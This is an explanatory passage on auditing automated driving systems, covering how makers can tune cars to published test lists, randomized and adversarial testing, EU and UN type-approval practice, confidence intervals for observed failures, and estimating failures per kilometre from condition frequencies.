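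A maker can tune a car to pass a published list of test cases. Suppose a system fails in 100 of 1,000 possible cases, and the official test consists of 20 of them. On average, it will fail two of the 20. A maker who corrects only those two gets a perfect score, and the car still fails in 98 cases. If the authority instead picks 20 of the 1,000 cases at random on the day of the test, this car has only about a 13% chance of passing them all.

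Adversarial tests are harder to prepare for because each run depends on how the car behaved in the last one, but this also means that two cars may face different attacks. If a search makes one car crash after 12 runs and fails to make another crash in 60, the second car may be safer, or the search may have been unlucky. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the range of severities, the rule for choosing the next run, the number of runs and the definition of failure, while keeping the actual cases secret until the test is over. Each car then gets its own sequence of runs, but the resulting limits are on the same scale.

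A tester can also combine the two approaches to look for signs of tuning. Suppose a car passes all 20 published cases but only 14 of 20 random cases from the same range. If the two sets were equally hard for the car, all six failures would fall in the random set by chance only about one time in 100. The tester would have good reason to suspect that the maker had prepared for the list, although the published cases might be easier.

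The EU rules already take a middle course by prescribing the types of situation but letting the authority choose values such as speed, target and curvature. The authority must record these values so that others can repeat the test. For the UN rules, the European Commission has proposed guidance under which assessors would pick scenarios to suit the system and its safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that these tests could take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (ODD), and could be virtual.

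According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal from the standards body SAE would let assessors identify situations missing from the maker's evidence and ask the maker to test them under an agreed protocol. This would fill gaps at the maker's expense, but it would also tell the maker which situations to prepare for. An assessor who uses this power should hold back a few cases for an unannounced check.

### From one failure to a claim about traffic

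A single failure disproves a claim that a system always handles certain conditions. If a car hits a dummy in fog that its maker includes in the ODD, and a competent driver would have avoided the collision, the auditor can report a fault without knowing its cause. But one failure in one run doesn't establish how often the fault occurs. The 95% confidence interval for the failure probability is 2.5% to 100%. Even with five failures in ten runs, the interval is 19% to 81%.

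With a measured limit, the auditor can make a more precise statement, such as "at a closing speed of 10 m/s on a dry road, this car fails in about 5% of cut-ins at a gap of 22 m". The auditor has to include the conditions and the software version, because the number may not hold for others. Wijbenga and colleagues point out that type approval was designed for products that stay the same, while AI-based systems can change after approval.

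Neither result shows how safe the car is in traffic. For that, the auditor also needs to know how often each condition occurs:

failures per kilometre = Σ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the number of times condition *i* occurs per kilometre and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the car fails when it does. Suppose a car fails half the time in close cut-ins in fog, which occur twice per 100,000 km, and half the time in even closer cut-ins in clear air, which occur once per 200,000 km. It would then fail 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 times per 100,000 km, or once every 80,000 km. If the foggy cut-ins were ten times rarer, the same track results would imply one failure every 286,000 km.

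The sum also leaves out every untested condition, so if the other figures are right, the real failure rate can only be higher. Recorded traffic can supply the frequency of common events such as cut-ins. For rarer events, the best source may be the yearly reports that EU makers have to file, but these go to the authorities and the Commission, and the rules don't require anyone to publish them. An outside auditor may therefore be able to prove that a car has a fault but unable to calculate how often it will cause a crash.

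The calculation is even less reliable for deliberate attacks, because their frequency depends on what people decide to do. According to heise online's *BSI* (2025), BSI examined 107 reports on vulnerabilities and incidents in the car industry for 2024 and early 2025. It classified 59 by origin, and 46 of those came from security analysis or research. Criminal use was still rather rare. Many of the cases involved Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or internet connections, so they don't show how often attacks with stickers or laser pulses occur. The rate of such attacks could also rise quickly once someone published a pattern that worked on a popular car.
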